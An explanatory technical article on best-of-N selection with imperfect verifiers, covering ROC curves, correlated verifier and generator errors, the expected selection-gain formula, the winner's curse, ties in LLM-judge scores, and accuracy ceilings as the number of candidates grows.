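# Best-of-N selection with imperfect verifiers: when the gain survives correlated errors

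## What is best-of-N selection, and how can a verifier be wrong?

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better output from a generative model without retraining it. The model (the generator) produces several outputs (candidates) for one task, an automated procedure (the verifier) scores them, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. People use the method for mathematical proofs, computer programs, chat replies and the work of software agents. It can help because language models sample their text at random, so a model asked the same question ten times may give four right answers and six wrong ones. Even an unreliable verifier can then improve the quality of the answer the user keeps.

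In steps:

1. Draw N candidates for the same task, each independently of the others.
2. Run the verifier on each candidate to get a score.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, study best-of-N alongside a related method, rejection sampling, in which the user fixes a threshold, draws one candidate at a time and stops at the first whose score reaches it. Best-of-N always uses N draws, while the number rejection sampling takes is unpredictable. It is small when the verifier is lenient, but sampling may never stop when the verifier is strict.

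Much of current practice comes from OpenAI's work on school mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a second model, the verifier, to estimate how likely a solution was to be correct. They then drew 100 solutions to each test problem and returned the one with the highest estimate. With the verifier, a model of 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed one of 175 billion that answered once.

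The system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used both procedures at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. In the first round, three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron model wrote 384 proofs per problem, and two of the versions judged each proof sixteen times in all. The system accepted a proof only if it was judged complete and correct all sixteen times. If no proof passed, the system revised its best-ranked proofs and judged again, for up to eight rounds. The last stage was plain best-of-N, in which the system marked up to three finalists 48 times each and submitted the one with the highest mean. It scored 30 points out of 42, one above the gold threshold, compared with its internal estimate of about 32. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave one point each and the models had given more. A separate jury of models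 later overrated the same proofs too.

### Kinds of verifier

Unit tests are short programs that run a candidate program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. For a sorting function, a test might supply the list 3, 1, 2 and require 1, 2, 3. A wrong program passes if its bug doesn't affect any of the tested inputs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured how often this happens on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, by running programs that had passed the original tests on a much larger test suite.

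A reward model is a neural network trained to give a response a numerical score. The verifier of Cobbe and colleagues was an early example. One source of error was its training labels, which depended only on the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number by faulty reasoning was labeled correct.

A judge is a language model instructed to assess a candidate answer. Dorner and colleagues asked Qwen and Llama models to reason about an answer and score it from 0 to 10, then averaged five scores. Judges need no tests or training labels, so people can use them where no mechanical rule defines correctness. But a judge can miss a gap that the generator left in its argument.

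Proof checkers such as Lean accept a proof only if every step follows by the rules of a formal logic. Stroebl and colleagues treat these checkers as oracles because they accept no wrong proofs. A checker may fail to confirm a correct proof, for instance by running out of time, but drawing more samples usually fixes that. The guarantee covers only the formal statement, so people still have to check that it means what they intended.

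### Ten candidates for one task

Suppose the task is to find the area of a triangle with base 9 and height 4. The answer is 18. A generator produces ten candidates, and a verifier scores each from 0 to 100.

| Candidate | Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | no | 95 |
| B | 18 | yes | 90 |
| C | 18 | yes | 85 |
| D | 18 | yes | 70 |
| E | 36 | no | 65 |
| F | 36 | no | 60 |
| G | 18 | yes | 40 |
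| H | 13 | no | 35 |
| I | 26 | no | 20 |
| J | 9 | no | 10 |

A candidate picked at random is correct 40% of the time. If the verifier accepts every candidate that scores 50 or more, it accepts three of the four correct candidates, a true positive rate of 0.75, and three of the six wrong ones, a false positive rate of 0.5. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, here three out of six. It is also the accuracy of accept-or-reject sampling, which returns one accepted candidate.

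All three numbers change with the threshold. At a threshold of 68, the verifier no longer accepts E and F, and precision rises to 0.75. At 92, it accepts only A, and precision drops to zero. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves.

Precision is measured over programs that pass the tests and the false positive rate over programs that are wrong, so a stronger model can have a higher value for both. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that pass HumanEval's original tests are wrong more often when a weaker model wrote them, so weaker models have lower precision. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that wrong programs pass more often when a stronger model wrote them, with rates of 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings hold because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs.

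Coverage is the probability that at least one of the N candidates is correct, and it depends only on the generator. If two different candidates are drawn at random from the table, 15 of the 45 possible pairs contain no correct answer, so coverage is 30/45, or 0.67. This is the most any verifier can achieve, and a perfect one would achieve it. The verifier in the table keeps a correct candidate in 24 of the 45 pairs, or 0.53. The selection gain is the quality of the kept candidate minus that of a random one, here 0.53 − 0.40 = 0.13, about half of what a perfect verifier would add. When the same verifier chooses from all ten candidates, it keeps A, which is incorrect, so the gain is −0.40.

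In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a verifier chose among five agent runs on each of 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. At least one run succeeded on 86 tasks, and the verifier picked a successful run on 80 of them. All five runs had succeeded on 50 tasks, so the choice mattered on only 36. The verifier got 30 of those right, counting any case where a successful run tied for first place as right.

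The quality of chat replies and essays varies by degree, so the more natural measure for them is the within-task correlation, which is how closely scores follow quality among candidates for the same task. (For the table, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, it is 0.41.) The within-task correlation can be much lower than the correlation across all candidates. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared a GPT-5 judge's scores with reference scores on 5,000 chat prompts, with four replies to each. The correlation was 0.47 across all replies but 0.27 within prompts, and selection captured only 21% of the gain from a perfect choice. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, so much of the agreement was about which prompts tended to get good replies, which doesn't help in choosing among four replies to the same prompt.

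Ties also weakened selection. The judge used only about twenty distinct scores and scored two-thirds of the pairs as equal. In a small example from Landesberg, four replies have qualities 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives them all the same score. The choice is then random, so the expected quality is 0.74 and the selection gain is zero, however well the judge tells easy prompts from hard ones.

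### What "better than chance" means

A yes-or-no verifier is useful for selection when its true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate. Acceptance then raises the probability that a candidate is correct, in the table from 0.4 to 0.5. Being right more than half the time is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A verifier that rejected all ten candidates would be right about six of them but useless for selection. One that accepted all four correct candidates and five of the six wrong ones would be right about only five of the ten, but its precision of 0.44 would still beat the 0.4 from a random draw.

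A graded score can be judged by how often a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance would give 0.5. In the table, the correct candidate scores higher in 18 of the 24 possible pairings, or 0.75. This proportion equals the area under the ROC curve, and Dorner and colleagues prove that when it is 0.5, going from one draw to two gains nothing. When quality is a matter of degree, the counterpart is a within-task correlation above zero. Both measures average over the whole ranking, but best-of-N with many candidates depends on the very top of it, so A could still win despite an area of 0.75.

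*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, a 2026 paper, reports an experiment in choosing among 32 answers to each of 512 school mathematics questions. With a perfect verifier, accuracy was 0.772, equal to the coverage. After the experimenters flipped half of the verifier's verdicts at random, accuracy fell to 0.211, no better than without selection. Selecting with a verifier that checked only the format of the answer gave about the same accuracy, 0.213, because format had little to do with correctness.

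### Four different correlations

Writers on this subject use "correlation" for at least four relations, and a number for one of them does not carry over to another.

The correlation between score and quality is the within-task correlation just described. Selection lives on it, and higher is better.

Correlation between the verifier's errors and the generator's is harmful. In the triangle task, the generator's most common mistake is forgetting to halve the product. At a threshold of 50, the verifier accepts all three candidates with that mistake and rejects the other three wrong ones. If the generator had made only scattered mistakes like those in H, I and J, the same verifier would have had a false positive rate of zero. A shared error is a mistake that the verifier tends to make on the same wrong answers that the generator tends to produce. The false positive rate therefore depends on both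 the verifier and the generator. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) concludes that one must measure it on the generator's own wrong outputs, since a verifier can do very well on random errors and badly on the generator's.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) isolated models' tendency to accept their own errors, using six models that answer questions about medical images. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones on average. Leniency alone could explain that figure, so the researchers also had each model judge the other models' wrong answers without knowing the source. After adjusting for lenient verifiers and for errors that are hard for any model to catch, they found that the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the wrong answer was the model's own.

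Two verifiers can also err together, and then a second opinion adds little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and recorded for each judge a 1 where it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators and a 0 where it agreed. The correlation between two such lists, averaged over all 36 pairs of judges, was 0.39. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write out what a correlation ρ does when two models with false positive rates p₁ and p₂ assess the same false claims:

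P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models accept false claims at rates of 10% and 5%, and their errors are independent, both will accept a given false claim 0.5% of the time. At a correlation of ρ = 0.4, this rises sixfold to 3.1%. The maximum is 5%, the lower of the two rates. Gorbett and colleagues studied fixed claims that neither model had written. They note that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output, so the correlation among a panel of judges is a poor substitute for measuring the errors a judge shares with the generator.

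The candidates' failures also correlate with one another, which limits coverage before any verifier is applied. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves an average problem from the MATH collection of competition problems 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give a coverage of 96%. Iyengar finds that coverage is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second generator helps less than one might hope, because the per-problem success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B correlate at 0.80.

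*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between a single verifier's errors on eight candidates for the same task. This is a different quantity from Kohli's 0.39. The candidates often share an answer format that a rule-based verifier parses incorrectly, or a task that is hard, and Xin does not separate the two causes. Adding more verifiers would not remove this correlation, because it comes from similarities among the candidates.

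## How much does a weak verifier gain when quality comes in degrees?

When quality varies by degree, selection gains a number of points rather than a higher chance of being correct. Suppose that score and quality are jointly normal, so that each follows the bell curve and average quality rises in a straight line with the score. Three quantities then determine the gain:

expected selection gain = r × σ × m(N)

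Here r is the within-task correlation between score and quality, σ is the standard deviation of quality among candidates for the same task, and m(N) is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

The derivation is short:

1. Express each candidate's score in standard deviations above the task's average. The N scores are then N standard normal draws, and the highest of them averages m(N).
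2. A candidate whose score lies z standard deviations above average has, on average, a quality r × z standard deviations above average, or rσz points.
3. The kept candidate has an average z of m(N), so its quality exceeds that of a random candidate by rσm(N).

The table gives the gain in points when σ is 10 on a 100-point scale.

| N | m(N) | Gain at r = 0.1 | Gain at r = 0.3 | Gain at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
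| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 10.3 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 17.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 25.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.2 | 9.7 | 32.4 |

Any positive correlation between the verifier's scores and true quality gives a positive gain, and drawing more candidates always increases it. Even a verifier barely better than chance therefore does no harm on average. These results assume that the verifier's errors don't depend on quality and that the distributions have normal tails.

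The gain grows so slowly with N that twelve candidates give half the gain of a thousand. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates m(N) by (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴ for N up to 100 million. Even at 100 million, m(N) is only about 5.7. A better verifier usually raises the gain more than a longer list does. With r = 0.27, a hundred candidates give a gain of 0.68σ, and doubling r to 0.54 gives the same gain with six.

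If the candidates are all equally good, σ is zero and even a perfect verifier gains nothing. A small σ also reduces the gain by lowering r. If the verifier's score is quality plus an independent error with standard deviation e, then r = σ/√(σ² + e²). With σ = 1, e = 2 and sixteen candidates, the gain is 0.79. Halving σ cuts it to 0.21, about a quarter, because the differences in quality shrink while the errors stay the same size.

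The gain is also only an average over many tasks. With two candidates, the chance of keeping the better one is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, which is 60% at r = 0.3. With sixteen candidates and the same r, the kept candidate is below the task's average quality about 29% of the time.

### Older uses of the formula

Breeders use the same formula to predict how much the next generation will improve if they breed from the animals that measure best. In lecture notes on genetics, Walsh (2016) writes this improvement as R = i·h·σ_A. The intensity i is how far the chosen animals stand above the herd, in standard deviations. The accuracy h is the correlation between the measured trait and the breeding value, the part of an animal's merit that its offspring inherit. The spread of breeding values is σ_A. If a breeder keeps the best of N animals, i is m(N).

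In 1951 the statistician William Cochran treated the general problem of selecting on one measurement to improve another. In the 1970s H. A. David and others developed a theory of concomitants. If items are sorted by score, the concomitant of the top score is the quality of the item that has it. David, O'Connell and Yang (1977), in *Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant*, tabulated the expected rank of such an item in true quality. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020), which applies the theory to a search algorithm, gives the average used above and the variance. For a weak verifier, the variance of the kept candidate's quality is close to that of a random draw, so single choices often go wrong.

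### The winner's score overstates its quality

If sixteen candidates have a quality spread of 1 and an independent scoring error with a spread of 2, their scores have a spread of √5, or 2.24. The highest score is on average 2.24 × 1.77 = 3.95 above the mean. The correlation between score and quality is 1/√5, or 0.45, so the winner's quality is on average only 0.79 above the mean. The other 3.16 points, four-fifths of the winning score's margin over the mean, come from scoring error.

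That fraction doesn't depend on N. Among a thousand candidates, the winner's score would be 7.25 above the mean and its quality 1.45 above. The gain in quality and the amount by which the score overstates it have both almost doubled. Anyone who judges the method by the winning scores will overestimate the gain by a factor of five.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. In its first example, three projects have the same value, and an analyst's estimates of them are right on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 too high on average. With ten projects, it is 1.54 too high. These figures equal m(3) and m(10) because, when the projects have the same value, the highest estimate's lead is entirely error.

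The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best project 73% of the time. They originally reported an average disappointment of 0.22 for this case, but corrected it to 0.54 the following year after finding an error in their simulation (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

The optimizer's curse itself does not require normal distributions, as Ben-Haim (2019) proves in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The winner has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's and a true value at most as high, so its overestimate is at least as large. If the estimates are unbiased, the best option's overestimate averages zero, so the winner's averages zero or more.

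The remedy is to shrink the winner's score toward the average. In the example, quality accounts for only a fifth of the variance in scores (the reliability is 0.2), so the best estimate of the winner's advantage over the average is 3.95 × 0.2 = 0.79. If every score is equally noisy, shrinking lowers the estimate of the winner's quality, but the winner is still the best choice.

Shrinking scores toward the average can change which candidate is chosen when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one candidate scores 3 points above average with a reliability of 0.2, and another scores 2 points above with a reliability of 0.5. Their expected advantages are 0.6 and 1.0, so the second is the better choice. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the same explanation for why small units tend to fill both ends of a ranking. Ben-Haim points out that it is difficult to know the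 distributions that the correction needs.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the normal model on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions. The researchers picked the version with the highest accuracy on a small sample of test questions and rescored it on the rest. With sixteen questions in the sample, the winner's lead over the average version on the remaining questions was between 1% and 51% of its lead on the sample, depending on the setting.

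The model predicted these ratios with an average error of 0.064 across nine settings and samples of 8 to 256 questions. Its predictions were too optimistic where a few very bad rewrites gave the quality distribution a long lower tail. Hu and Tang also estimated the reliability from the scores, without the held-out questions, and used it to shrink the winners' leads. With sixteen questions, this cut the average overstatement from 5.0 percentage points to within 0.6.

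After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions in their experiment improved on the version they would replace. Choosing the best of four rewrites can therefore give a positive selection gain over choosing one at random, even when keeping the old instructions would be better.

### Errors common to all candidates cancel

If a judge scores every answer to a task ten points too high, the same answer still comes first. Only errors that differ between answers affect the choice. Arbuzov makes the same point about leaderboards, where a bias can change the winner only if it favors some models over others.

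If the error in the example keeps its total variance of 4, but 3 of that is common to all sixteen candidates and 1 is separate for each, the verifier is as noisy as before across many tasks. Within a task, however, r rises from 0.45 to 0.71, and the gain rises from 0.79 to 1.25. The verifier also overstates the winner's quality by less, 1.25 on average instead of 3.16, because the common part of the error averages zero over tasks.

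In Hu and Tang's experiment, all four versions shared part of the error because they were tested on the same questions and against the same earlier version. A similar overlap may explain the 0.53 correlation Xin found between a verifier's errors on candidates for the same task. Such correlated errors don't affect which candidate scores highest to the extent that they shift all scores equally.

A fixed acceptance threshold gives no such protection. The judge will accept more bad candidates on a task it scores ten points too generously and reject good ones on a task it scores ten points too harshly.

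### A test with chat replies

A perfect verifier would gain σm(N), so an imperfect one recovers a share r of the possible gain, whatever N and σ are. Landesberg derived this benchmark and compared it with the 5,000-prompt experiment. With a within-prompt correlation of r = 0.27, the GPT-5 judge should have recovered 27% of the possible gain, but it recovered 21%. It picked the best of the four replies 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

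The four replies were hard to tell apart. Two came from Llama-3.3-70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama-405B. Landesberg also had a fifth reply to each prompt, a deliberately bad one written by the 70B model. Including it raised recovery to 67% and the global correlation, across all prompts and replies, from 0.47 to 0.82. The same judge did better because the bad reply was easy to spot. A correlation measured on such a mixture would badly overstate how well the judge can choose among good replies.

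Agreement about prompts accounts for most of the original 0.47. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The part of the global correlation that comes from ranking replies to the same prompt is therefore

0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.06

If the agreement about prompts stayed the same, a judge that ranked the replies to each prompt at random would still have a global correlation of 0.41, and one that ranked them perfectly would have only 0.63.

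Landesberg then ran five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

In every row, recovery is within six percentage points of what the within-prompt correlation predicts. The global correlation overestimates recovery in every row, although it ranks the five judges correctly. It may be good enough for choosing among judges that score the same replies, but it predicts the gain poorly.

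Other results fit the formula less well. In a pilot with four fresh replies from a single generator, the usual form of best-of-N, GPT-4.1-mini had a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 with GPT-5.2's scores but recovered only 2% of the possible gain. That figure is very uncertain because the pilot had 24 prompts. In a separate comparison, also with GPT-5.2 as the reference, GPT-4.1-nano had the same correlation and recovered 2%. The formula is a reasonable first estimate, but a measured within-prompt correlation doesn't guarantee the predicted gain.

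### Ties

The formula assumes that scores never tie, but in a sample of 500 of Landesberg's prompts, responses tied for the GPT-5 judge's top score 99% of the time. Landesberg names ties, non-normal tails and noise that varies with quality as reasons why recovery fell short of 27%.

A coarse scale alone would not cause so large a loss. In Landesberg's simulation, recovery was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with twenty levels, and 40.8% with five. The GPT-5 judge used about twenty values, which would have been enough, but it often gave the same score to similar replies to the same prompt. Asking for a finer scale may not help if the judge keeps using the same few scores.

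Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that a finer scale did not reduce ties when GPT-4o scored pairs of replies from the RewardBench collection. It gave both replies the same score 17% of the time on a scale of 1 to 9, and 20% of the time on a scale of 1 to 99. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. The usual practice keeps only the most probable score, but Wang, Zhang and Choi averaged over the probabilities. If a judge puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 for one reply, and 60% on 7 and 40% on 6 for another, the usual practice gives both a 7, while averaging gives 7.4 and 6.6.

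When the judges scored without reasoning first, averaging raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% and that of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, from 72.2% to 79.3%. When GPT-4o had given both replies the same score on the nine-point scale, the better reply had the higher average 72% of the time, so rounding to one score had discarded information about which reply was better.

Another way to break ties is to run the judge several times. Landesberg averaged five scores per reply, which cut ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%. But accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, evidently because averaging broke many of the ties almost at random.

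Rescaling the scores without changing their order can't help, because the same candidate still wins. When Landesberg tried one such rescaling on the five judges, their global correlations rose by about 23% on average, but recovery barely changed.

### Comparing replies in pairs

A judge can also compare two replies side by side and choose the better one. Landesberg had GPT-5 do this for 7,000 pairs whose replies it had already scored separately. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible gain recovered rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed, GPT-5 chose the better reply 78.5% of the time. It was right on 66% of the closest pairs and 94% of those furthest apart.

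These figures are for best-of-2, and 500 of the pairs set a normal reply against a deliberately unhelpful one, which made the overall recovery look better. With four candidates, pairwise comparison lost its advantage. Landesberg had judges score the four replies to each prompt separately and also compare all six possible pairs. Recovery was lower with the comparisons, falling from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

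In an earlier analysis with GPT-5, by contrast, recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3% in best-of-4. That analysis used 3,741 prompts, but hardly any had all six comparisons, so Landesberg treats it as exploratory. The two checks with complete comparisons are small but closer to how someone would use the method.

Accuracy on pairs can also overstate how well a judge picks from a longer list. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on sets of runs by AI research agents, each containing one verified run and four to seven flawed ones. The judges were less accurate at picking the verified run from the whole set than at scoring it above a single flawed run. Some of that drop follows from the size of the set alone, because the verified run has to outscore every flawed run in it. A judge therefore also needs to be tested at the value of N that the user intends to use.

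## What happens when answers are simply right or wrong and N grows?

When answers are simply right or wrong, selection can do no better than pick a correct answer every time, so the gain from raising N is limited. With an imperfect verifier, the success rate can level off well below 100%. The normal model, in which quality varies by degree, instead predicts a gain that keeps rising with N.

Suppose a generator solves a task with probability p, and the verifier has a true positive rate of τ and a false positive rate of f. The user draws N independent candidates, picks one at random from those that pass, and submits nothing if none pass.

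1. The chance that a candidate is correct and passes is a = τp.
2. The chance that it passes at all is s = a + f(1 − p).
3. The chance that at least one of N candidates passes is 1 − (1 − s)^N.
4. A candidate that passes is correct with probability a/s, the verifier's precision.

Multiplying the last two gives

success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar proves this formula and a version for several generators. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success levels off at a/s, because more draws make it more likely that some answer passes but don't make a passing answer more likely to be correct.

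The table gives the success rate for p = 0.3 and two verifiers, one lenient (τ = 0.9, f = 0.2) and one strict (τ = 0.5, f = 0.05).

| N | Coverage | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.997 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

For the lenient verifier, a = 0.27 and s = 0.41, so the ceiling is 0.66. By sixteen draws the generator has almost certainly produced a correct answer, but the user still submits a wrong one a third of the time. Nine draws reach 99% of the ceiling. The strict verifier does much worse at first because it rejects half of the correct candidates, but it catches up at eight draws and ends higher, so the best threshold depends on N.

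The ceiling is above the generator's own accuracy exactly when τ is larger than f, because

a/s − p = p(1 − p)(τ − f)/s

and everything on the right except τ − f is positive. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derive the same dependence on τ − f, which statisticians call Youden's index.

The ceiling is easiest to work out in odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Acceptance multiplies the odds by τ/f. With the lenient verifier, this factor is 4.5, which raises odds of 3 to 7 to 1.93 to 1, a probability of 0.66. Halving f to 0.1 would raise the ceiling to 0.79, while a perfect τ of 1 would raise it only to 0.68. To reach 0.95 with τ = 0.9, f would have to be about 0.02. Extra draws can make up for correct candidates that the verifier rejects, but not for wrong ones that it accepts.

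### Why one draw can be worse than no verifier

At N = 1 the lenient verifier lowers success from 0.30 to 0.27, because it rejects a tenth of the correct candidates and the user has no other candidate to submit. It also rejects most of the wrong ones, but this doesn't raise success because submitting nothing also counts as a failure.

Iyengar found a larger loss on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that a model has to resolve by changing the code. A single attempt by an open 32-billion-parameter agent resolved 32.5% of the issues. After a language model filtered out the attempts it rated more likely wrong than right, only 25.1% of the issues had a correct fix.

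The loss disappears if the user submits a rejected candidate when nothing passes. Mukherjee and colleagues analyze a batch procedure with such a fallback. For the lenient verifier, submitting a random rejected candidate would give 0.30 at N = 1 and 0.45 at N = 2. The fallback matters less as N grows, because fewer tasks end without an accepted candidate. It is a bad idea when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

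### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The formula applies to a single task, so using an average p overstates the ceiling when tasks differ. Suppose p is 0.55 on half the tasks and 0.05 on the rest. The average is still 0.3, but the lenient verifier's ceiling is 0.85 on the easier half and 0.19 on the harder half, where most answers that pass are wrong. The average ceiling is therefore 0.52, not the 0.66 obtained from the average p.

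The false positive rate f also varies between tasks. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs for problems from CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming tasks, against each problem's public tests and then against its full set. On most problems, no wrong program passed the public tests, but on a few problems many did. Where f is zero, precision is 1 and success can keep rising as long as the generator keeps finding solutions. The average success rate over all tasks can therefore keep rising slowly at values of N where the formula, which uses one average f, predicts no further gain.

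### Keeping the highest score

Many verifiers score each answer, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Dorner and colleagues show that accuracy on a task then depends only on p and the verifier's ROC curve.

The case N = 2 is simple. Both candidates are correct with probability p², and exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p). In the mixed case, the correct one scores higher with probability A, the area under the ROC curve. Accuracy is therefore p² + 2p(1 − p)A, and the selection gain is

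p(1 − p)(2A − 1)

With p = 0.3 and A = 0.75, the gain is 0.105. A perfect verifier would gain 0.21.

For larger N the whole curve matters. Let T(F) be the true positive rate at the threshold where the false positive rate is F, and let

ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

be the chance that a random candidate scores below that threshold. Then

accuracy = 1 − N(1 − p) ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF

The subtracted term is the chance that a wrong candidate wins. Any of the N candidates could be that winner, and each is wrong with probability 1 − p. A wrong candidate's score is equally likely to fall at any F between 0 and 1. It wins if the other N − 1 candidates all score below it, which has probability ψ(F)^(N−1). For a perfect verifier, T(F) is always 1 and the formula reduces to coverage, 1 − (1 − p)^N.

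As N grows, the winner comes from ever closer to the top of the scores, so the limit depends on how the ROC curve leaves the origin. If its slope there is T′(0), accuracy tends to

T′(0)p / (T′(0)p + 1 − p)

This is the accept-or-reject ceiling with the slope replacing τ/f. A slope of 3 means that a correct candidate is three times as likely as a wrong one to get one of the very highest scores. If some share of the correct candidates scores above every wrong one, the curve starts above zero and accuracy tends to 1.

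Dorner and colleagues also prove that accuracy never falls as N grows if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it only gets flatter from left to right. When the curve is concave, candidates with higher scores are more likely to be correct. If a verifier gives its highest scores to a particular kind of wrong answer, the curve starts flat and then steepens, and sampling more candidates can lower accuracy.

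### Why results at small N don't reveal the limit

Suppose there are three yes-or-no verifiers, again with p = 0.3, and the user submits a random rejected candidate if no candidate passes. This is the same as best-of-N with only two possible scores.

| τ | f | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.405 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.405 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
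| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.405 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

All three verifiers have an area of 0.75 under the ROC curve, so testing them only on pairs of answers would not distinguish them. The verifier that rejects half of the correct answers but accepts no wrong ones is by far the best. The one that accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones improves little beyond N = 4.

Testing up to N = 10 or N = 100 doesn't establish what accuracy will approach as N grows. Dorner and colleagues prove that if accuracy with one verifier approaches a limit below 100%, then for any chosen N there are other verifiers that give arbitrarily close results up to that N but have a limit of 0% or 100%. If the ROC curve is concave, accuracy can't fall as N grows, but a limit of 100% is still possible.

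A rare wrong answer with a very high score lowers accuracy more as N grows. Suppose a verifier gives its highest score to a wrong answer that the generator writes once in 680 draws, but otherwise always picks a correct one. That wrong answer lowers accuracy by 0.15 percentage points at N = 1 and 9 points at N = 64. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) uses such cases to prove how many answers any method needs to reliably measure the curve of accuracy against N. For 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, the paper's method used 79,133 answers to estimate accuracy to within about three points at every N up to 64.

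In practice most curves seem to flatten early. Sarkar and Baichoo examined 185 sets of scored answers, and the median curve came within about three points of its best value by N = 10. This suggests that very large N will add little more, though a particular verifier may behave differently.

Best-of-N also uses more draws than it needs to reach the limit, because it keeps drawing after a candidate has passed. With the middle verifier in the table, rejection sampling, which draws until a candidate passes, takes 2.5 draws on average and succeeds 56% of the time, while best-of-3 succeeds 47% of the time. Dorner and colleagues prove that, when the curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws.

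They checked the theory on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MATH500 (500 competition problems), with Qwen3 and Llama models as generators and judges. For a few individual questions, they drew 1,000 answers each, estimated the judges' ROC curves, and compared the predicted accuracies with those from simulated selection. The predictions were close, but the curves and the simulations came from the same answers, so this confirms the formulas but is little evidence that they can forecast accuracy from a small sample.

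On one GSM8K question, several judges gave almost the same best-of-N accuracy up to N = 3, and then their results diverged. The same happened across the whole GSM8K test set, with answers written by the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The judges Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B did equally well with few draws, but a gap opened as the number of draws grew. On both datasets, rejection sampling was ahead of best-of-N at first, but best-of-N caught up later.

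### Unit tests and weaker models

The verifier's precision limits how well many draws from a cheap model can replace a strong one. If the strong model's accuracy on a single draw is higher than the precision of the cheap model's accepted answers, no number of draws will close the gap.

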